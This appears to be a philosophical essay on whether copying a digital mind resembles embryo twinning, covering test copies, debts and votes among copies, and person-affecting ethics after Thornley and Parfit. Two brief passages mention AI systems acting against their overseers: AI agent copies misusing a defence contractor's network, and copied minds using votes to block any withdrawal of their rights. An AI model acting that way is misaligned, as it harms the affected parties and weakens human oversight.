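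The last suggestion is what people feared in 1993. Massey dismissed talk of embryos for "spare parts" as crazy speculation, since infertile couples would be trying to have a baby. His prediction about couples doesn't settle whether the other uses would be wrong. Conceptionists think they would be, because each half is a human being and nobody may dismantle one child to save another. People who think an early embryo is not yet anybody will see little difference between growing tissue from a frozen twin and growing it from a few cells set aside at birth. On either view, being a twin doesn't seem to affect whether the use is wrong, though it makes the tissue a better match.

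Ada's backup is also kept in reserve, but nobody loses anything when it is used. Growing tissue from a frozen embryo uses up the embryo, whereas the engineer can start Ada's file and still have the file. The file also doesn't need to be a person to be useful. Even if storing a frozen twin is wrong because the twin is a human being in suspended life, that reason doesn't apply to the file, since nothing in it is alive or thinking.

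The digital version of the genetic test should worry us more. Suppose the engineer has written an update and doesn't know whether it will damage Ada's mind. He starts a copy from the file, installs the update, watches what happens for a week and deletes the copy. This is like testing one half of an embryo for the benefit of the other, except that the copy has Ada's mental life and an embryo has none. If the update causes constant terror, someone will have spent a week in terror. The fact that Ada is fine doesn't excuse this, just as Betty's being fine wouldn't excuse a surgeon who practised on Chloe.

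So people who don't object to the frozen twin may have reason to object to the test copy. A conceptionist who does object to the frozen twin can let the engineer keep as many files as he likes, provided he doesn't run them.

### A twin born ten years later

If the clinic thaws the second half after ten years, Chloe will be a baby when Betty is in primary school. The protocol's preamble mentions serious "medical, psychological and social" difficulties for the people involved, and some are easy to imagine. Chloe would grow up seeing what she was likely to look like at every age. If Betty was musical, their parents might expect Chloe to be musical too. If Betty had died, they might want Chloe to replace her.

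These risks are real, but they come from parents' expectations, and parents who expected less could largely avoid them. Younger siblings already grow up in the shadow of older ones. Chloe would also have different teachers and friends and live in a different decade, so Betty's life would be a poor guide to hers. A clinic might reasonably counsel parents about these risks, but it is harder to see why they justify a prison sentence.

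Suppose the engineer starts Ada's file ten years late, while the first Ada is still running. The copy can read about ten years in the life of someone who began with exactly her character and memories. She can learn much more from this than Chloe could from Betty. If the first Ada took a job and hated it, the copy has good reason to turn it down. She might find this useful, or feel that someone else had already made her choices.

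The copy's real difficulty is that she remembers having a home, a job and close friends on Monday, and wakes to find that someone else has had them for ten years. Her friends are older, and some may not want a second Ada. Chloe arrives with no past, so she has lost nothing. Expectations don't cause the copy's loss, so lowering them won't remove it. If starting a file late is objectionable, this loss seems a better reason than the worry about living in an older twin's shadow.

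### Savings, debts and promises

When Betty and Chloe are born, each has all the rights of any other baby, and nobody has to divide anything between them. The embryo owned nothing and had promised nothing. But an adult mind may have savings, owe money and be on the electoral roll. Suppose that Ada has £1,000 in the bank and owes a friend £1,000 when the engineer copies her. Here are some simple rules the law could adopt:

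| | Each mind has it in full | The minds share it | Only the mind on the first machine has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's savings | The bank owes £2,000 | They have £1,000 between them | The copy has nothing |
| Ada's debt | The friend can collect £2,000 | The friend can collect £1,000 once, from either | The copy owes nothing |
| Ada's vote | A thousand copies add a thousand votes | A thousand copies and Ada have one vote | The copies are adults who can't vote |

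Sharing a money debt between the two minds looks best. If only the mind on the first machine owed it, Ada could escape the debt by copying herself and shutting that machine down. If each mind owed it in full, the friend would profit from a copying that had nothing to do with her. If the copy receives half of Ada's savings, it seems fair for her to take on half of the debt, even though she didn't exist when Ada borrowed the money. If the engineer gives her nothing, it seems fairer for her to start without debts, as twins do.

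Promises vary more in how they apply to copies. If Ada promised to water a neighbour's plants, either mind can do it, which frees the other. If she promised to keep a secret, both must keep it, because the secret is out as soon as one of them tells it. Dividing every obligation in half would therefore be a mistake, and so would assigning them all to the original.

After the copying, each mind should answer only for her own promises and crimes, as Betty and Chloe do.

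### Counting the culprits

It may be hard to find out which copy did something. In a story by Arbel and colleagues, two FBI agents visit someone three months after the internet upgrade because that person's home network has been using a defence contractor's. One AI agent and its seventeen copies were involved, along with other companies' systems, some of which no longer exist. An investigator who can't tell whether Betty or Chloe left a hair at a crime scene at least knows there are two suspects, but here it's unclear whether there was one wrongdoer or eighteen.

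Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI systems. *Thin* identity connects an AI system's action to a human who may have to answer for it. *Thick* identity separates AI agents into lasting units, each with its own consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent responsible. They think the law will need both, because owners won't be able to watch everything their agents do, and penalizing the wrong agent won't deter anyone.

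Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court, but it could act only through a digital certificate. The AI managing the company could give its subordinates limited permissions. Since a careless manager might lose the company's money and computing power to agents with other aims, managers would have an incentive to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Companies that did this badly would run out of resources. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, each surviving company would behave like a single agent that responds to the threat of a fine.

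If a company holds Ada's savings and debts, copying her changes neither, and her friend knows whom to sue. This avoids most of the difficulty that copies create for property and debts. A court can also fine the company. Deleting one copy may not deter an agent that cares only about its project, because the other copies can finish it, but a fine makes the project harder.

But a unit that suits the courts may not be a person. Arbel and colleagues say their reasons are practical and don't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. If a hundred copies of Ada shared the same goals, they could form one unit for liability and still feel pain separately. We would never treat Betty and Chloe as one person just because they agreed about everything. And if the company paid a fine for what one Ada did, the Ada who had tried to stop her would be poorer too. That is also true of shareholders and employees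 in ordinary companies, but they can leave and exist elsewhere, which a copy that depends on the company's computers may not be able to do.

### One instance, one vote?

Schwitzgebel counts voting among the rights a person normally has. If each of Ada's copies is a person, the natural rule is "one instance, one vote", where an *instance* is a single running copy of a program. We already treat twins this way. Chloe gets a full vote at eighteen, even though she came from the same embryo as Betty and even if she usually agrees with her.

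But the rule would let the engineer add a thousand voters the night before an election. They would all start with Ada's opinions, so a party that had persuaded her would gain a thousand votes. Parents can also try to raise children who vote as they do, but that takes eighteen years and often fails.

Giving Ada and her copies one vote between them would prevent this. But even after twenty years apart, when they disagreed about most things, they would still have to share that vote because they once had the same memories. It's hard to see why a shared past should count against them when it doesn't count against twins. Limiting who may make copies, and how many, would leave each mind with an equal vote, but it would restrict Ada's freedom to copy herself, which looks a lot like having children.

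All of this assumes that Ada is a person, which the people writing the rules may not know. Schwitzgebel calls an AI system's personhood "debatable" when one could reasonably think either that it might be a person or that it falls far short of one. He argues that if we treat such systems as persons, we may sacrifice human interests for things that have no comparable interests, and if we don't, we may commit terrible wrongs against persons. Copying makes both mistakes larger. Denying the vote to a thousand Adas would disenfranchise a thousand people if they are persons, while granting it would give an engineer a thousand votes if they aren't.

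The mistake may also be hard to correct. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists the rights of digital beings among the issues that could require hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and recommends designing institutions for them early. For example, copies who had received the vote could use it to defeat any attempt to take it away.

One compromise is to give each copy her own vote after a waiting period of some years. Children wait because they are immature, but a copy of an adult starts with that adult's maturity and knowledge of politics. She would have to wait because someone might have created her to win an election. Eighteen years would probably be long enough to discourage that, though it wouldn't stop someone willing to plan that far ahead.

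## Is a copied mind an extra person in person-affecting ethics?

A thousand copies of Ada would be hard to govern, but each might enjoy her life. Suppose the engineer has no bad motive and expects one more copy to live well. Does this give him a reason to make her? If she would be a new person, many people would say no, since nobody has a duty to create happy strangers. But if copying Ada gives Ada more life, his reason might be as strong as a doctor's reason to cure a patient.

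### Extra people

On a *person-affecting view*, the moral weight of someone's welfare depends on whether that person exists now, actually exists, or will exist whatever we choose. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley traces the appeal of such views to two claims. The first, the *Person-Affecting Restriction*, is that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody. The second is that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. Together they imply that creating a happy person doesn't make the world better. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's words, we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

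An *extra person* is someone whose welfare a person-affecting view discounts because her existence depends on the choice. Some versions count everyone who doesn't exist yet as extra, and others count everyone who will never exist. On a third version, the easiest to work with, a person is extra if she exists in only one of the two outcomes we are choosing between.

These views also differ about what we may do to create a good life. In a case adapted from Thornley, Nicholas has a life worth 100, or 99 if his parents have a second child, Vivianne. On a *hard* view they must not have her, however good her life would be, because Nicholas would be worse off and she would be an extra person. On a *soft* view they may have her if her life would be good enough, but they never have to.

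Suppose a couple can conceive this month and have a child whose life is worth 1, or wait and have a different child whose life is worth 100. On a *narrow* view both possible children are extra, so the couple may do either. On a *wide* view they must wait. A wide view first pairs each person who exists in both outcomes with themselves, then pairs different people if both outcomes have anyone left over. The two children form such a pair, so conceiving now counts as giving a child a life worth 1 when she could have had one worth 100.

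### An embryo that a doctor can split

Suppose a doctor can decide whether a six-day-old embryo splits. If she leaves it alone, it will grow into Dora, whose life will be worth 80. If she splits it, it will grow into Betty and Chloe, whose lives will each be worth 60, perhaps because twins are more often born too early. The embryo feels nothing, so its first six days add nothing to anyone's welfare.

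On the *total view*, we add up everyone's welfare, and the outcome with the larger sum is better. Since 120 is more than 80, it is better to split the embryo. On a person-affecting view the doctor also has to know who would exist either way, and that depends on what happens to the original. These are the verdicts on a hard view:

| What happens at the split | Non-extra welfare if she leaves it | Non-extra welfare if she splits it | Verdict |
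|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement: the embryo ends and two girls begin | 80 | 0 | Leave it |
| Budding: the embryo is Betty, and Chloe is new | 80 | 60 | Leave it |
| One human being is now in two places | 80 | 120 | Split it |
| There were two from the start, who would otherwise share a body for life | 80 + 80 | 60 + 60 | Leave it |
| Shared stage, if Dora would have been one of the twins | 80 | 60 | Leave it |
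| Later stage: both girls continue the embryo | 80 | 120 | Split it |
| No individual exists yet, on a narrow view | Nobody's | Nobody's | Either |
| No individual exists yet, on a wide view | 80 | 60 | Leave it |

The first row gives numbers for McMahan's tragedy. If the embryo is a human being who would have become Dora, and it stops existing when it splits, the doctor has taken 80 from someone who exists either way. On a hard view, two good lives for extra people don't make up for that loss. On a soft view they might, so the doctor may perhaps either split the embryo or leave it wherever the table has "Leave it" because a twin is extra.

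The third row assumes that we should add one human being's two lives together. If we averaged them instead, she would have 60 and the doctor should leave the embryo alone. The shared-stage row assumes that Dora would have been one of the twins, but after a symmetrical split it's hard to see what could determine which one she would have been. If she would have been neither, the last two rows apply.

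The total view avoids nearly all of this. But if two human beings would have shared Dora's body for life, her 80 counts twice, and 160 is more than 120. Thornley objects to counting this way. Suppose a woman's life would be worth −100, where a negative number means the life is bad for her, and we could split her at once into two women with lives worth −99 each. If there were two people in her body all along, each gains 1, so we should split her, although that nearly doubles the suffering.

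### Ada alone or in two runs

On Monday night the engineer has a similar choice. If Ada continues alone, the rest of her life will be worth 80. If he copies her, there will be two runs worth 60 each, perhaps because they must share her savings and compete for the same work. The two runs will do different things, so Kent's doubts about counting exact repeats don't apply.

The first six rows of the table carry over. If Ada ends at the copying, she loses 80. If she continues on the first machine and the copy is somebody new, she loses 20. If she is on both machines, or if both minds count as continuing her, she gains 40. The last two rows don't carry over, because Ada already exists. A doctor who thinks an early embryo isn't yet anybody can say there is no one for her choice to harm, but the engineer has to consider what the copying does to Ada.

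Ada's past also contains welfare, which causes trouble for accounts on which two minds shared that past. Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, imagine six people dividing a cherry pie. The first sixth of the pie would give any of them 32 units of enjoyment, and each further sixth gives half as much as the one before. One of the six will divide into a hundred people next week. If those hundred already share her body, then compared with equal shares, giving her the whole pie means the other five lose 160 units in total, while the hundred gain 31 each, or 3,100 in total. So anyone who adds up welfare person by person should give her the whole pie.

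If Ada's successors share her past, every good day she has had counts once for each copy the engineer later makes. The six days that Betty and Chloe shared don't raise this problem, because they contained no enjoyment to count twice.

The replacement account also seems less plausible when there is a mind. On this account, Ada ends, but two minds wake up on Tuesday who remember her Monday, miss her friends and mean to finish the novel she was writing. It is hard to believe that she loses as much as she would if the engineer deleted her and never started the file. Yet on a hard view, the replacement account puts her loss at 80 in both cases.

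### Parfit's division case

Parfit's argument that she hasn't lost as much uses a case he called My Division, which is like Guenin's case of Oliver. Surgeons divide Parfit's brain between two bodies, and both patients remember his life. Parfit (1984) thinks it best to say that neither patient is him, but that he shouldn't therefore regard the division as being like death. Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, restates the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

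1. If the surgeons had transplanted one half of his brain and destroyed the other, the patient would have been him.
2. In My Division, his relation to each patient is intrinsically the same as it would have been to that single patient.
3. He can't be both patients, so in My Division this relation isn't identity.
4. It contained everything that matters when there was one patient, so it still does when there are two.
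5. So identity is not what matters in survival.

According to Parfit, what matters is *Relation R*, a combination of psychological connectedness and continuity. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) explains the difference. A person at two times is *connected* to the degree that her beliefs, intentions, memories and character have stayed the same. She is *continuous* if a chain of strong connections links the two times, even if hardly any memory lasts from one end to the other. Parfit thinks Relation R matters whatever causes it, so if a machine scanned him, destroyed him and built a replica from the scan, that would be about as good as ordinary survival. If he is right, Ada's relation to each of her successors contains what matters, whichever machines they run on.

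An embryo has no mind, so it doesn't have Relation R with Dora, Betty or Chloe. On Parfit's view, it therefore has no self-interested reason to prefer Dora's 80.

Parfit thinks we have less reason to care about our distant futures because connectedness fades. Steuwer doubts this, arguing that someone who learns she will develop Alzheimer's disease and then be tortured should dread the torture just as much as if her memory would stay intact. The disagreement makes little difference to the engineer's choice, because Ada's memories would also fade if she ran on alone.

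When we ask may matter more. Parfit imagines a scanner that damages his heart, leaving him a few days to live while his replica starts a new life on Mars. He compares those days to half-hours he had actually lived through after taking a sleeping pill that erased his memory of them. In such a half-hour he was cut off from his own future much as the dying man is cut off from the replica's, and nobody would say that he was about to die. He concludes that a brief overlap between his life and the replica's hardly matters. If the replica had already lived apart from him for forty years, he thinks his relation to it would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival.

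By that standard, if Ada's first machine burns out on Friday, the copy is worth almost as much to her as it was on Monday night. Parfit admits that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. It is easier to judge what copying does for Ada on Monday night, when both lives are still ahead of her.

### Thornley's Anna

Thornley uses Parfit's fission case to argue against person-affecting views. Surgeons can split Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The people who wake up are Lefty and Righty. Without the operation, Anna's whole life will be worth 80. With it, her life before the split will be worth 70, and Lefty and Righty will each live a *branch* worth 100, where a branch is the stretch of life from the split onwards.

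Thornley considers six answers to who a person-affecting view should count as extra if the surgeons don't operate. For each answer, the table shows how much non-extra welfare the operation produces, for comparison with Anna's 80. The last two columns cover two other operations that Thornley introduces later.

| Who is extra? | Anna 70, then 100 and 100 | Anna 10, then 90 and 10 | Anna 10, then 60 and 60 |
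|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Only Lefty | 170 | 20 | 70 |
| Only Righty | 170 | 100 | 70 |
| Each is half-extra | 170 | 60 | 70 |
| One is, but it is indeterminate which | 170 | 60 | 70 |
| Neither | 270 | 110 | 130 |

If both are extra, the first operation yields 70, and on a hard view the surgeons must not perform it, even though it seems better for Anna and gives two other people wonderful lives. Her relationship to each of Lefty and Righty includes everything that could matter. If the surgeons destroyed the right half of her brain, so that only Lefty woke up, she would have a good life followed by a wonderful one, which is better than 80. It is hard to see how Righty's waking up too could make things worse for her. On a soft view the surgeons may either operate or refuse, but Thornley thinks that even this goes against the spirit of the Person-Affecting Restriction.

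Thornley rejects the second and third answers because the two halves of the brain could be exactly alike, which leaves no good reason to count only Lefty or only Righty as extra. The next two answers amount to counting half of each branch, if we treat the indeterminacy as an even chance. They give a sensible verdict on the first operation, so Thornley changes the numbers:

1. An operation that gives Anna 10, then Lefty 90 and Righty 10, is better for Anna than no operation. With Lefty alone she would have 100, and Righty's mildly good life can't make that worse for her.
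2. An operation that gives Anna 10, then Lefty and Righty 60 each, is better for her still. Lefty loses 30 and Righty gains 50, so the total is higher and the branches are equal.
3. So the operation with two branches of 60 is better for Anna than no operation.

But if we count half of each branch, this operation comes to only 70, and on a hard view the surgeons must again refuse something better for Anna.

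Perhaps Anna should care half as much about each successor when there are two. Thornley replies with a case in which the successors' lives are bad. Suppose that only Lefty will wake up, and Lefty's branch will be worth −100. Anna can arrange for Righty to wake up too, with a branch worth −10, but Lefty's branch will then be worth −180. Halving both values and adding them gives −95, so on this view the change is an improvement for Anna, even though Lefty suffers far more and Righty suffers too.

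The same steps work for Ada. Suppose the engineer had a third option, with a run worth 90 on the first machine and a run worth 10 on the second. The run of 90 is better for Ada than a single run of 80, and adding a second run that is just worth living doesn't cancel that gain. Two runs of 60 seem better still. So copying is better for Ada than running on alone. But if the copy is an extra person, or each run is half-extra, copying counts as only 60, less than the 80 from running on alone, and on a hard view the engineer must not copy her.

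But the halves of Anna's brain were alike, whereas one of Ada's runs is the program that never stopped. This is a reason to say that only the copy is extra, but whether it is good enough depends on whether what matters in survival can pass through a saved file. If Parfit is right that the cause is unimportant, a good life for the copy is still good for Ada on Monday night. If Olson is right to prefer that the kidnappers torture his duplicate, the copy's good life isn't good for Ada, and 80 alone is better for her than 60. If the engineer instead shut down the first machine and started the file on two new ones, someone who agrees with Olson would have to say that Ada loses everything.

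### If neither successor is extra

On the last answer, all three operations beat Anna's 80, so nobody has to refuse something that is good for her. But the problems people hoped to avoid by rejecting the total view come back.

If none of the copies is an extra person and we add up their welfare, a large enough number of lives barely worth living can outweigh a smaller number of wonderful ones. Suppose the engineer can either let Ada run alone with a welfare of 80 or replace her with 81 copies with a welfare of 1 each. He must make the copies, because their total welfare is 81. Thornley calls the version with human beings *Repugnant Fission*.

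If a copy isn't an extra person, creating someone can also take priority over helping someone. Suppose the engineer has a spare machine. He can use it to run a copy of Ada, whose life will be worth 60, or lend it to a hospital, where it would spare a patient pain, a benefit of 59. Running the copy then counts as good for Ada, so he must run it and leave the patient in pain. Thornley thinks this is at least as implausible as having to create a new person instead of relieving the patient.

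The third problem concerns the far future. Thornley imagines that humans reproduce a little like amoebae, splitting after seventy years, and that if humanity survives there will be a hundred quadrillion wonderful seventy-year branches. The eight billion people alive now could make their own lives barely worth living to raise the chance of this future by a tiny amount. Thornley says the view requires them to do so if the increase is at least about eight in ten million. But eight billion divided by a hundred quadrillion is about eight in a hundred million, so the threshold is ten times lower than Thornley says, which makes the view more demanding.

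Defenders of person-affecting views must therefore either treat successors as wholly or partly extra and reject outcomes that are better for the people who already exist, or treat successors as non-extra and accept these three results. They could avoid some of the results by changing how they add up welfare or treat small probabilities. Thornley replies that defenders of the total view could make the same changes, so the changes give no reason to prefer a person-affecting view.

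Thornley also sketches a shorter argument against person-affecting views. If there is no fact about whether a successor is the original, only a choice about how to describe her, then our duties can't depend on the answer, but on person-affecting views they do. Parfit thought that such questions were empty in this way. Thornley has some sympathy for the argument but doesn't rely on it, since many philosophers think that questions of identity do have answers. The blog post *Person-moment affecting views* contrasts person-affecting views with the idea that, beyond all the physical facts about Alice and an upload of her brain, there is a further fact about whether they are the same person.

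The problem also arises for *critical-level views*, which subtract a fixed amount from each life before adding. If the amount is 50, Dora's life contributes 30 and the twins' lives contribute 10 each, so the doctor should leave the embryo alone. In Ada's case, if both runs belong to one life, we subtract 50 once, and copying her contributes 70, against 30 for a single run. If they are two lives, copying her contributes only 20. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley presses this kind of objection with a machine that replaces a man's cells with somebody else's, a few more at each setting. At some setting he stops living the same life, and the value of the outcome drops sharply because of a few cells. Thornley takes this as a reason to prefer the total view.

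### Replies to the dilemma

PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, lists *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* in the 2026 volume of the journal *Ergo*. Published replies are still hard to find, but when Thornley posted the introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2024, Michael St Jules suggested an answer in the comments.

St Jules proposes counting only the best branch as non-extra when all the branches are good. Anna then has 80 without an operation, 100 with branches of 90 and 10, and 70 with two branches of 60. This blocks the second step of Thornley's argument, because the equal branches are now worse than the unequal ones. It also avoids Repugnant Fission, since 81 copies worth 1 each count as 1. Copying Ada counts as 60, so the engineer should not copy her.

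Awkwardly, the rule would require the engineer to give Ada's two runs 100 and 1 rather than 99 each. On Monday night, Ada has exactly the same ties to both runs, so it's unclear why she should ignore the one that goes badly. St Jules also suggests a gentler rule on which each further branch counts for less than the one before. If each branch counted half as much as the next better one, Ada's two runs would total 90, which beats 80, and 81 copies worth 1 each could never reach 2. Both results are attractive, but the second run's life matters as much to her as the first run's life does to the first run, and the rule gives no reason to count it at half.

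In another comment, St Jules argues that Repugnant Fission isn't so bad, because it is worse for no one. He compares it to choosing an enormously long life that is barely worth living at each moment over a shorter, wonderful one. If that choice seems wrong, he thinks the problem is adding up welfare within a life. The comparison has some merit, but a person who chose the long life would get all of its welfare, while each of Ada's 81 copies gets a welfare of only 1. Thornley makes a similar point, that everyone living a mediocre branch is continuous with someone who would otherwise have had a wonderful life.

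Steuwer's work, which predates Thornley's paper and has a different target, suggests another reply. Steuwer accepts for the sake of argument that Relation R is what we have reason to care about in our own futures, but denies that this changes moral theory. In particular, it can still matter morally that a loss to one person is not made up by a gain to another. A defender of person-affecting views could similarly say that Ada has reason to look forward to the copy's life, but that the copy counts as somebody else when we decide who owes what to whom. However, the Person-Affecting Restriction is about what is *better for* people, and it would be odd if Ada had every self-interested reason to want the copy to have a good life, yet this was no better for her.

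The second and third answers may also deserve another look. *Must Objects Which Undergo Fission Cease to Exist?* (2026) disputes the common argument that, for both split brains and identical twins, it would be objectionably arbitrary for the original to be one successor and not the other. If the paper is right, Anna might be Lefty, and only Righty would be an extra person, even though the halves were alike. The surgeons couldn't tell which one she was, so they would presumably give each possibility an even chance. The operation with two branches of 60 would again come to 70.

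This time the defender can reply that if Anna will be exactly one of the two, and identity is what matters in survival, then 70 is all she can expect from the operation, and refusing it is better for her. No one has violated the Person-Affecting Restriction, and the first half of Thornley's dilemma loses its force. But the defender then has to reject Parfit's argument and explain why Anna's tie to Lefty, which was enough when he woke up alone, might contain nothing that matters because Righty woke up too.

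### Do twins show that both copies are extra?

Most people would naturally say that Betty and Chloe are both extra people. Nobody thinks that a doctor who splits an embryo benefits the embryo, however well the girls' lives go. Someone might conclude by analogy that copying Ada does not benefit Ada.

But the embryo had no mind, so its splitting can't show whether splitting preserves memories and aims. If twins seem like extra people because the embryo had no psychological tie to them, that reason fails for Ada, who has such ties to both successors. If they seem extra because neither girl is numerically identical to the embryo, that reason may also apply to Ada's successors, at least when both runs start from the file. But it assumes that being extra depends on identity, which Thornley's argument challenges.

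The comparison with twinning doesn't help in the other direction either. A defender of the replacement account may say that splitting an embryo is no loss because its life continues in two bodies, but Ada isn't an organism, so this is no reason to think that copying is good for her. A better precedent would be a woman who split at thirty with her memories in both halves, as in Anna's case, but this has never happened.

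Digital minds might also divide and merge at will, which would make "extra" harder to apply to them than to twins or Anna. Schwitzgebel imagines a mind that becomes a thousand copies on Tuesday. On Wednesday they recombine into one individual who remembers all thousand Tuesdays. On Thursday it divides again, and this time 200 of the copies leave for good. Schwitzgebel asks how many votes such a being should have, but it is just as hard to say who is extra. If Tuesday's copies are extra, we discount a thousand good days that somebody will remember on Wednesday as her own. The 200 who leave on Thursday seem more like new people, but that morning they may be no different from the 800 who will come back.
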